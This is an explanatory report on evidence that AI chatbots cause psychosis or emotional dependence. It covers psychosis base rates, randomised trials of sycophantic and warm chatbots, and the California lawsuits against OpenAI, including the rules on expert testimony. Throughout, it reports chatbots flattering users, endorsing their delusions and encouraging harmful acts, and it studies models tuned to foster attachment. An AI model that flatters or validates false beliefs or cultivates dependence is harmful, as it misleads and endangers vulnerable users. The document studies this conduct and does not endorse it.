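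In the same post, OpenAI reports that its latest version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the version it replaced. But OpenAI chose these test conversations because models were likely to fail them, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Multiplying the 560,000 people by the older version's 73% failure rate, which gives about 400,000, is therefore not a reliable way to estimate how many people ChatGPT was mishandling each week.

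The Danish study also found 0.07%, but the match is a coincidence because the two figures measure different things. Olsen and her colleagues counted psychiatric patients whom a chatbot might have harmed in any of several ways over nearly three years. OpenAI counted members of the public who showed signs of one type of emergency in one week. Its figure is more than a year old, and the company said at the time that its estimates might "change materially" as its methods and users changed.

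### How many first episodes to expect by chance

These counts all lack an estimate of how many chatbot users would become psychotic anyway. Researchers who pooled studies published between 2002 and 2017 estimated that 26.6 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year (uncertainty range 22.0 to 31.7).

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If those users fall ill at the pooled rate and chatbots have no effect, the number of first episodes among them in a year will be

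1,200,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 ≈ 319,000

or more than 870 a day.

If chatbots doubled the risk for the heaviest 1% of users, those 12 million people would have about 6,400 first episodes instead of about 3,200. The extra 3,200 cases would be a serious harm, but they would raise the total among all users by only 1%.

The doubling and the 1% are invented, and the baseline depends on who the users are, including where they live. Healio (2017) describes a study that found 6 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 people a year in Santiago, Spain, and 46.1 in Paris, an eightfold difference. The table shows how much the choice of rate matters.

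| New cases per 100,000 a year | First episodes without any chatbot effect | Extra cases if risk doubles in the heaviest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (Santiago) | 72,000 | 720 |
| 22.0 (low end of pooled range) | 264,000 | 2,640 |
| 26.6 (pooled estimate) | 319,200 | 3,192 |
| 31.7 (high end of pooled range) | 380,400 | 3,804 |
| 46.1 (Paris) | 553,200 | 5,532 |

The right row is hard to choose. In the same study the rate was highest in men aged 18 to 24, so if ChatGPT's users are younger than the general population, the pooled estimate is probably too low for them. The mix of countries could make the estimate too high or too low. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the user base is becoming more global, and a rate measured in a few cities may not fit users in India or Brazil. The calculation also assumes that the same 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT all year. None of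 this changes the 1% rise, because the extra cases grow or shrink in proportion to the baseline.

The calculation makes the press reports less surprising. Without any chatbot effect, the heaviest 1% of users would have about 60 first episodes of psychosis a week. In October 2025, when ChatGPT had 800 million users, they would have had about 40. At that rate, the cases expected by chance in nine days could have outnumbered the nearly 50 people in crisis whom the New York Times had found by that November. Not all of those 50 were psychotic, and a chatbot would not have encouraged everyone who became psychotic by chance. But many people who become psychotic want to talk about their new beliefs, and a sycophantic chatbot would often agree with them. Some very disturbing transcripts would therefore exist even if the replies had made nobody worse.

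The overlap is especially large among young people. University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* cites data from RAND, a research organisation, showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use AI for mental health advice, and notes that psychosis most often begins at these ages. If chatbots had no effect and people about to fall ill used them at the same rate as their peers, 22% of first episodes at that age would still occur in people who had been asking AI for such advice.

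By the same arithmetic, a real harm could easily go unnoticed. The pooled estimate is uncertain by nearly 20% in either direction, too imprecise to reveal a 1% rise. A clinic that normally sees 100 first-episode patients a year would see about 101 at most. In Central Denmark, the pooled rate implies about 370 first episodes a year. If 1% of residents were heavy users, doubling their risk would add about four cases, and doctors who rarely ask about chatbots would probably not notice them.

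Any increase would also be slow to appear. According to the NIH research grant summary *Development and validation of an electronic health record prediction tool* (2020), about 100,000 young Americans have a first episode of psychosis each year, and treatment often starts one to three years late. Some people who fell ill during the sycophantic update of April 2025 may not have seen a psychiatrist yet.

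National figures could still rule out a very large effect. At the pooled rate, about 2.1 million of the world's 8 billion people would have a first episode each year. If chatbots doubled the risk for all 1.2 billion users, there would be about 319,000 extra cases a year, a rise of about 15%. In a country where half the population used chatbots, clinics would see about 50% more new patients. The Harvard psychiatrist John Torous expected a wave of patients that never came, which is some evidence against an effect that large but much weaker evidence against a smaller one. Even if chatbots made first episodes ten times as likely in the heaviest 1% of users, cases among users would rise by only 9%. The rise would be smaller at a clinic that also treats people who don't use chatbots, and staff might attribute it to normal variation between years.

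First-episode statistics would also miss most amplification, however common it was. The number of first episodes stays the same if a chatbot worsens the delusions of someone who has had schizophrenia for ten years, or turns a mild first episode into a severe one. Most of the Vanderbilt cases were of these kinds.

OpenAI could avoid some of these problems by looking only at its heaviest users, where a doubling would be much easier to see. But that group may have more illness anyway, since the survey by Buck and Maheux suggests that people with early symptoms use chatbots more often. If the heaviest 1% had twice the average risk before they first used ChatGPT, they would have about 6,400 first episodes a year even if the chatbot caused none, the same number as in the example where it caused half of them.

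## Randomised trials on emotional dependence

Heavy chatbot users may have been unwell before they began. Researchers usually address this problem by assigning people to chatbots at random, which should spread those who are already lonely or fragile roughly equally across the groups. A later difference between the groups is then probably due to the chatbots.

Researchers can't study psychosis with randomised trials, both for ethical reasons and because first episodes are too rare. At the pooled rate of 26.6 per 100,000 people a year, they would have to run a month-long trial of 2,000 people about 23 times to expect one case by chance. Dependency is easier to study because mild attachment to a chatbot is common and usually does little damage. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028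 British adults before a trial. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily.

### What the questionnaires measure

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run jointly by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI, which used four questionnaires. The researchers adapted the emotional dependence questionnaire from a scale about dependence on other people. It covers whether users feel they need the chatbot and how distressed they are without it, but not whether they have lost anything by using it. A man who badly misses his chatbot on a camping trip could score highly even if he still sees his friends every evening.

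The scale for problematic use measures excessive or compulsive use that damages other parts of life. This is closer to what most people mean by dependency, but the scale relies on users to notice and admit the damage.

The other two scales measure how lonely people feel and how much contact they have with friends and family, but not why. If the invented patient Anna's best friend moved abroad, both scores would get worse whatever her chatbot did. None of the four scales measures false beliefs, so the trials that use them mostly concern the dependency half of the claim about chatbots.

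### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 Americans, of whom 981 completed the four weeks and met the conditions for inclusion. Participants had to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics (such as what they were grateful for), non-personal topics (such as how history shaped technology) or anything they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people.

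Random assignment most clearly affected how much time people spent with the chatbot. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and people with text averaged 4.4, although the text figure is an estimate. The effects on wellbeing were small. The table shows differences in points on scales that span three to five points, adjusted for starting scores and time spent.

| Outcome | Engaging voice instead of text | Personal topics instead of free choice | Heavier daily use |
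|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Contact with people | +0.03 (may be chance) | no clear difference | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

The expressive voice and the intimate topics both went with less dependence, the opposite of what many people would have expected. These results are less secure than they look, however, because they are adjusted for time spent chatting, and the version people received affected how long they talked. If the voice led everyone to chat for two extra minutes, a six-minute voice user would be the same sort of person as a four-minute text user. The adjustment would instead compare her with a six-minute text user, who was keener on chatbots to begin with. The voice would then seem to reduce dependence even if it had no effect on it.

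The right-hand column shows how scores differed for people whose daily use was one standard deviation (a measure of spread) above average. These people ended the trial lonelier, more dependent and with less human contact. But they chose how much to use ChatGPT, so this is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and also felt lonelier by the fourth. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not account for this, because the partner left later. The abstract says that use "correlated" with these outcomes, but one of the paper's headings says that it "impacts" loneliness, which the design can't establish.

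OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), adds that a small number of people used the chatbot far more than the rest, and that the worst changes were among the heaviest users. Among the top tenth by usage, the most common group was the one with an engaging voice and no set topic. But even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, while Eugene Torres, the accountant in the New York Times report, spent up to 16 hours a day.

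On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, and they acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. They first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so they would have missed any attachment that formed in the first few days. A trial that randomly assigned people to five minutes or two hours of chatbot use a day would test the effects of heavy use much better.

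### What flattery does to users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) tested the effects of agreement itself in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged them wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the difference sycophantic replies made, in points on seven-point scales.

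| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Likelihood of asking again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it was no less persuasive.

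These are large effects for such short exchanges. They are also relevant to delusional spirals, because they are direct evidence that an agreeable chatbot can make ordinary people surer of something they already half believed. But a grudge against a flatmate is very different from a delusion, and Cheng and colleagues measured it only once.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. The gap between the groups may therefore come partly from criticism making people humbler. The word "dependence" in the title is also too strong, because it refers to higher trust and a stated willingness to come back after a single exchange, and both could simply reflect enjoying the exchange.

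*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial that included the missing comparison. The trial assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it twelve times over three weeks. A second step removed any leftover praise from the neutral chatbot's replies.

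After three weeks, people with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for the neutral version. They were also nearly as willing to take a problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. But they spent just as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and their mood was no different. The trial used topics in which the user was doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so the effect of flattery may be smaller in everyday use.

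### Chatbots that try to be friends

Kirk and colleagues came closest to testing dependence directly. They found a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that appeared when the model behaved as if it wanted a relationship, such as by joking, claiming feelings or showing personal interest. They added or subtracted this pattern to make five versions of the model, from very cold to very warm. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to one version each for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished.

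Researchers who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it. A smoker may crave the tenth cigarette of the day but hardly enjoy it. At first, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher with the warm versions and grew faster over the month. People who had talked to a warm version also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

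In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern. When the conversations were also emotional, as they would be with a real AI companion, the estimate was one more for every 11 people.

The pattern depends only on the direction of change, so it can include someone whose sadness rose slightly from a very low level. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and people are often a little sad when something ends. The researchers also let participants spend extra time saying goodbye, and 44% did. These goodbyes may not show attachment, because the coldest version also got many, and overall the warm versions did not get significantly more than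 the cold ones. Some participants were probably just being polite.

The warm versions had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month in very slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

One result does concern beliefs. Participants with a warm chatbot moved about 5 points on a 100-point scale towards thinking that AI really is conscious, while a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once showed no such shift. AI consciousness was also the most common delusional theme in the Human Line Project's reports. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious, and many sane people are unsure, so this is evidence that a chatbot's manner can push people towards the belief, but not that it can cause a delusion.

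Memory seems to matter less than warmth. Kirk and colleagues found that giving some participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations had little effect on attachment. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people received relationship advice over five days from a chatbot that had no information about them, remembered their earlier chats or had their answers to a survey. Feelings of closeness depended more on repeated use than on how much information the chatbot had.

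### Trials that found benefits or no effect

Some companion chatbots have appeared harmless in trials. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people talked to a companion or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The companion had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, but its users reported a stronger desire to connect with other people after one week and after two. This could be a benefit, if the chatbot made human company more appealing, or a sign that it left them wanting something it couldn't provide.

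*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial of Flourish, an app whose chatbot, Sunnie, leads American students into short wellbeing exercises. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), reports that in what appears to be the same trial, emotional and general wellbeing improved among students who got the app compared with those who did not. Since the app combines conversation with exercises, either could have caused the improvement. Flourish is also a much more controlled product than the chatbots in the press cases.

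Whether a chatbot appears to help can depend on what it is compared with. According to the same review, companions relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal did. But in another study, texting a companion every day helped less than texting a randomly chosen human peer. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. Still, a lonely person with nobody to text might benefit from a chatbot, even if it would be a poor substitute for a friend.

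### Taking the chatbot away

As people who have never used AI become rarer, researchers have begun to study what happens when regular users stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked whether participants had used ChatGPT on another device.

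People who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person, but their emotional state did not change significantly. A difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they could use AI again. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had started asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas.

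This is the best evidence so far that ordinary chatbot use displaces some human contact, but it has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in. The two-week group earned $80 for staying off chatbots and the one-day group $5.71, and the extra money may have made it easier to go out. More of the one-day group also dropped out (26% against 14%).

The trial also gives some reason to doubt that the hours of use themselves made Fang and colleagues' heavy users lonely. If they had, the people who used ChatGPT most each day should have gained most from stopping, but Zhao and colleagues found no link between daily use and the size of the gain. People who had held an account for longer did gain more.

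The sample probably left out the most dependent users, because participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who could not imagine a fortnight without a chatbot companion would have refused. Zablocki would have said that people who accept so small a payment have low exit costs.

### Is dependence only a preference?

Sceptics can reasonably object that all this treats a preference for something useful as dependence. People also rely on their glasses and feel annoyed when they lose them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of chatbot, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Calling that choice dependence because a researcher disapproves of it would repeat a mistake from the brainwashing dispute, when parents took a religious commitment they disliked as proof that their child could no longer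 choose.

The usual reply is that withdrawal, failed attempts to stop and the loss of other relationships distinguish dependence from a preference. Researchers can measure all three, but some are better evidence of dependence than others.

Withdrawal is hard to interpret. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) followed 11 South Korean workers, selected because they used language models often and depended on them, who kept diaries while going without the models for four days. An office worker will be distressed if she loses a tool she needs for a deadline, but she would feel the same about losing her laptop. In Zhao and colleagues' much larger trial, 81% of those in the two-week group who completed the final survey had stayed off AI throughout, without a significant change in mood, so severe withdrawal can't be common among people like them.

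Losing human contact doesn't establish dependence either. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of phoning his mother may be able to stop whenever he likes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained companionship to lower wellbeing and less human contact. It was not a trial, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned. Among those who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether, so many companion users can quit, but nobody knows what happened to the 743 who did not return.

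Failed attempts to stop are the strongest evidence against the objection, because they show people acting against their own wishes. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) quotes a Reddit user who kept deleting a ChatGPT account but wrote, "I am unable to stop". *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found teenagers who quit Character.AI and returned days or weeks later, some of whom asked others how to avoid a relapse. One return might only be a change of mind, but someone who repeatedly tries and fails to leave has more than a preference. These posts show that some people have this problem, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

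The objection therefore holds against Cheng and colleagues' use of the word, and probably against most of the small average effects in these trials, but not for a minority of users of unknown size. Dick Anthony once proposed looking for members of a religious group who wanted to leave but couldn't. That test was difficult to run inside a commune but would be fairly easy with chatbots. A company could ask a random sample of users whether they wanted to cut down, then check their logs three months later. If most of those who wanted to cut down had done so, dependency would be rare. If many were using the chatbot as much as before, researchers could randomly offer half of them a blocking tool and see whether their lives improved.

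## The lawsuits against OpenAI and what experts may tell a jury

Claims that chatbots cause delusion and dependency are now before the Californian courts. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued by Judge Stephen Murphy on 3 February 2026, combined twelve suits against OpenAI into the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, proceeding number 5431. One judge will manage the evidence and the arguments about experts for all twelve, although each can still have its own trial. OpenAI supported combining the suits. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, opposed it, as did First County Bank, whose suit concerns a murder-suicide.

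Murphy paused the suits until a permanent judge took over. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still approving the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The plaintiffs' allegations therefore remain untested at trial.

### What the plaintiffs claim

The petition that the San Francisco Superior Court granted describes the first eight suits. Five concern deaths, including those of two teenagers, and survivors brought the other three. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively, failed to warn users of its dangers, and acted negligently and unfairly. The features they blame are its memory of intimate details, human-like warmth, sycophancy, tendency to prolong conversations and constant availability. According to the petition, these features made users psychologically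 dependent and could replace human relationships.

The petition also states that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". This is a claim of general causation, and it implies that chatbots can induce psychosis rather than amplify it, but the lawyers don't have to prove it to have their cases combined. They attribute "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight users, although no diagnostic manual lists it.

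The plaintiffs in all eight suits blame GPT-4o for harm that arose in or after April 2025. The sycophantic update was available for less than a week that month, so most of them will probably have to show that the ordinary version was defective too.

Allan Brooks, the Ontario father who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, is one of the three survivors. In Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, his lawyers say he was 48, had no history of mental illness and had used earlier versions of ChatGPT for months without trouble before he spent more than 300 hours with GPT-4o in 21 days, or over 14 hours a day. They say he withdrew from his family and business and, at the chatbot's urging, publicised his discovery widely, which damaged his reputation.

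The earlier months help Brooks's case because they suggest that he could use a chatbot safely until the product changed, but they don't rule out other causes. Anyone who chats for 14 hours a day is probably losing sleep, and OpenAI's experts will want to know whether the poor sleep or the long chats came first. OpenAI could also argue that Brooks never had a delusion in the strict sense, since a conversation with another chatbot convinced him that the idea was wrong. Whether he had a delusion matters less in court than in a clinic, because he can seek damages for distress and a ruined reputation without a particular diagnosis.

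A man with bipolar disorder brought a different sort of claim in July. He alleges that he shared his delusions with ChatGPT, which deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Because he alleges amplification of an existing illness, his experts would have to explain how much worse he became than he would have been without ChatGPT, but they would not have to say that a chatbot can make a healthy person psychotic.

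Some plaintiffs may avoid the medical question almost entirely. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They cite delusions among many other harms, and say that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated emotion to make users dependent. A state may be able to prove that a company misled the public without proving why any particular user fell ill. In March a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case of this kind, about the safety of Instagram and Facebook (Michigan Public, 2026).

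### OpenAI's defences

In a Florida case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman says that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned, and that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

This argument is strongest when a user harms someone else, as in the murder-suicide suit. It applies less well to Brooks, whose alleged injury happened in the conversation itself. OpenAI could still say that it could not have recognised his trouble among hundreds of millions of users. The plaintiffs would probably cite OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania each week, which suggests that the company can detect some of them. But that estimate includes false alarms, and a system good enough for counting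 such users may be too inaccurate for deciding whom to cut off.

OpenAI has several arguments against causation. At ordinary rates, hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users would have a first episode of psychosis every year even if the product were harmless. People who are becoming ill may use chatbots more because of the illness. Users also shape what a chatbot writes, as Ms A did. The plaintiffs can reply that a chatbot should be designed to be safe for users who are ill or who ask for something unwise. That is a reasonable design standard, but it doesn't establish that the design made anyone worse.

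### When a judge can exclude an expert

These arguments will depend heavily on expert witnesses. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected to need about 15 experts for the first eight suits alone. In *Social Media Cases* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court explains the California decisions that determine which experts a jury can hear.

The main California case on expert testimony is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). The state's Supreme Court told trial judges to exclude an opinion if it is speculative, rests on material that experts could not reasonably use, or isn't supported by that material. The judge asks only whether the evidence could reasonably lead to the opinion or whether the expert has made a "leap of logic", and must not choose between competing experts or settle a scientific controversy.

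*Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024) shows how far an expert can go beyond published research. A son claimed that diesel exhaust at work had caused his father's lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. His expert calculated that such exposure would cause between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers per million people, and concluded that exhaust was more likely than not a cause of the father's. The trial judge excluded the opinion because no study had linked diesel exhaust to the disease. The appeal court reversed that decision, reasoning that the first victims of a new hazard "should not be barred from having their day in court" simply because the research is unfinished.

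Brooks's lawyers will no doubt quote that passage. But the expert's numbers are weak evidence about one man. At the higher figure, exhaust causes one extra cancer for every 258 people exposed. To judge whether exhaust probably caused the father's cancer, we would also need to know how many of those 258 would have developed the same cancer without it. The appeal court left such weaknesses for the railway's lawyers to point out at trial.

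The plaintiffs' expert in *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023) had what looks like better evidence, a randomised, placebo-controlled trial of a diabetes drug in which more patients on the drug than on placebo went to hospital with heart failure. But the trial's researchers had not expected this result, and warned that it might be a false positive because they had tested for many outcomes. The expert admitted it could have been chance, but still concluded from that trial alone that the drug caused heart failure. He ignored human studies that had found no link, and used animal studies that he conceded he wasn't qualified to analyse. The trial judge excluded his testimony, and the appeal court agreed.

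The decisions to admit an expert with no study of the precise disease and exclude one with a randomised trial are compatible because, under Sargon, courts examine an expert's reasoning more than the strength of the evidence. An expert on chatbots could probably testify that the research is limited and explain why it still points towards harm. An expert who relied on a single alarming result and ignored the rest of the research would risk being excluded.

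### Eleven experts on social media

Kuhl applied these decisions on 22 September 2025, in a proceeding that includes thousands of suits. The plaintiffs say that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube addicted and harmed children. They offered eleven experts on general causation, and the companies asked Kuhl to exclude all eleven.

The companies' main objection concerned Section 230, a federal law that protects online businesses from liability for what other people post. They argued that the experts could not separate the harm done by posts from the harm done by features such as endless scrolling. Kuhl replied that a company can be liable for a harmful design even if nobody would have been hurt without the posts. She added that an expert on general causation doesn't have to exclude every other cause.

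She also made a weaker argument. Many studies had linked social media to poor mental health regardless of what the participants were viewing, and she thought this tended to suggest that design was responsible. But a study that doesn't record what people watched can't rule out the videos as the cause.

OpenAI would find it harder to blame third parties, because its own model writes the replies. But the plaintiffs' experts will have a similar problem separating the effect of ChatGPT's design from the effect of the user's own ideas, or of talking about them all night.

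The companies' other objections concerned weaknesses like those in the chatbot research. Many of the studies measured social media use and mental health at the same time, so they could not show which came first. One of the experts, the paediatrician Dimitri Christakis, cited a survey in which frequent users had a 35% higher risk of persistent sadness, and accepted that sadness might lead people to use social media. Kuhl left this for cross-examination. She let experts combine many imperfect studies, partly because researchers can't run a trial in which participants don't know whether they are using social media.

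Kuhl also didn't require the experts to have been consistent. The psychologist Eva Telzer had recently co-written an article calling the link between social media and adolescents' wellbeing "inconclusive". Jean Twenge had first learned of the Bradford Hill considerations, a checklist for judging whether a link is causal, from a blog post by another of the plaintiffs' experts, and had then used them. Kuhl thought the companies could raise such points in front of the jury. The companies also made a mistake about Telzer, at one point quoting her as saying something in a video that she had not said there.

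The table shows what happened to the ten experts whom the companies challenged individually. The companies challenged the eleventh, Stuart Murray, only in their general motion, which failed.

| Expert | Background | Kuhl's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Drew Cingel | Researcher on children and media | Admitted |
| Anna Lembke | Addiction psychiatrist | Admitted |
| Dimitri Christakis | Paediatrician | Admitted |
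| Ramin Mojtabai | Psychiatrist and epidemiologist | Admitted |
| Eva Telzer | Psychologist and neuroscientist | Admitted |
| Jean Twenge | Psychologist | Admitted |
| Gary Goldfield | Senior research scientist | Limited: could not say what the companies "knew or should have known" |
| Kara Bagot | Psychiatrist | Limited: could not testify about the companies' intentions |
| Arturo Bejar | Former safety engineer at Meta | Limited: could say that features encourage excessive use, but not that they cause mental illness |
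| Lotte Rubaek | Psychologist who treats self-harm | Excluded as an expert on general causation |

Rubaek's exclusion is the most relevant to chatbots. She had more than eighteen years of clinical and research experience, led a Danish team that treats young people who injure themselves, and had sat on Meta's own panel of experts on suicide. But she had not systematically reviewed the research on social media. Diagnosing a patient and identifying what contributed to that patient's injury is a different skill from determining what notifications or beauty filters do to children in general, and Kuhl found no reliable method connecting Rubaek's work with patients to a conclusion about those general effects.

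Margaret Singer's interviews with former members left a similar gap. A psychiatrist who has treated a dozen patients with delusions about ChatGPT would be in much the same position as Rubaek. The psychiatrist might be a valuable witness about those patients, but a judge could well stop her from telling a jury that chatbots cause psychosis.

### The first verdict

The first trial after Kuhl's ruling ended in March 2026. The plaintiff, Kaley, was 20 and said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and worsened her mental health. Her case is therefore closer to the claim that chatbots cause dependency than to the claim that they cause delusions. Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, and decided that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing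 her harm. They report an award of $3 million, but the final total was $6 million.

Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* reports that jurors voted 10 to 2 on negligence and harm and 9 to 3 on damages, after a trial of almost eight weeks. A civil verdict in California requires at least nine of twelve votes.

Kuhl refused the companies a new trial in June and again rejected their Section 230 argument, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). She wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley regardless of its content. Google will appeal and Meta expects the ruling to be overturned, according to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026). In August, lawyers were still arguing over whether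 to combine the second and third trials, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*.

The verdict shows that jurors can accept a claim of addiction by design after hearing experts from both sides. Like Robert Kropinski's victory over Transcendental Meditation, which an appeal court overturned, it doesn't settle the science and may not survive an appeal.

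### Why the plaintiffs don't need a theory of free will

Singer and Ofshe faced a harder test in *Fishman*, where the court weighed it heavily against them that no professional body had endorsed their theory. The companies before Kuhl pointed out that the main diagnostic manuals don't list social media addiction, and that a 2024 report by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had not found that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. But Kuhl held that an expert could disagree with such bodies and explain why. By that standard, Singer could not have been excluded just because the American Psychological Association said it lacked enough information to take a position.

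The plaintiffs also have less to prove than Singer did. Singer had to show that persuasion had removed a person's capacity to choose. For his negligent design claim, Brooks has to show that OpenAI designed ChatGPT carelessly and that the design was a substantial factor in his harm, but he doesn't have to show that he was unable to stop using it.

Anna, the invented patient, had lost a relative and was sleeping badly before her long nights with the chatbot, whose flattery then turned a passing idea into a fixed belief. If she sued, she could win even though grief and lack of sleep also contributed. Kuhl compares such cases with that of an employee who becomes depressed after being wrongly sacked during a divorce, where jurors have to decide how much of the depression came from the sacking. But if Anna would have fallen just as ill that spring without the chatbot, its design made no difference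 and can hardly have been a substantial factor. The new test removes the question of free will, but jurors would still need to consider how often people like Anna fall ill without a chatbot.

### What OpenAI could still keep from a jury

Kuhl's ruling doesn't bind Schulman, because both are trial judges, but Sargon and the appeal decisions do. Kuhl ruled on the experts almost three years after her proceeding began in October 2022. The ChatGPT plaintiffs filed their petition in November 2025, so at the same pace a similar ruling would come in late 2028, and the research may have changed a lot by then.

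On present evidence, the opinion a court is most likely to exclude is that ChatGPT can induce psychosis in a healthy person. Goldfield could draw on many meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. An expert on chatbots and psychosis has little beyond case reports, chat logs, surveys and simulations. Under *Garner*, an expert may reason from incomplete evidence. But to be honest, the expert would have to include the Vanderbilt study, which found few cases that a chatbot seemed to have set off. An expert who left that study out and relied on the chat logs alone would be like the expert in *Onglyza*.

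Experts may also struggle to apply results from one chatbot to another. Kuhl let the social media experts treat the platforms as a group, partly because the companies had offered no good evidence that the platforms differed. OpenAI would have evidence that its chatbots differ, because GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o when researchers replayed real conversations. A study of GPT-5.4, or of another company's chatbot, may therefore be weak evidence about the version that Brooks used.

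OpenAI is also likely to challenge automated labelling. A plaintiff might want an expert to tell jurors that a language model had classed, say, 80% of a chatbot's messages as sycophantic. Under California's version of the Frye test, OpenAI could argue that specialists don't yet accept this technique. The models' labels have often differed from people's. The plaintiff would be safer having people read the important messages and showing those messages to the jury.

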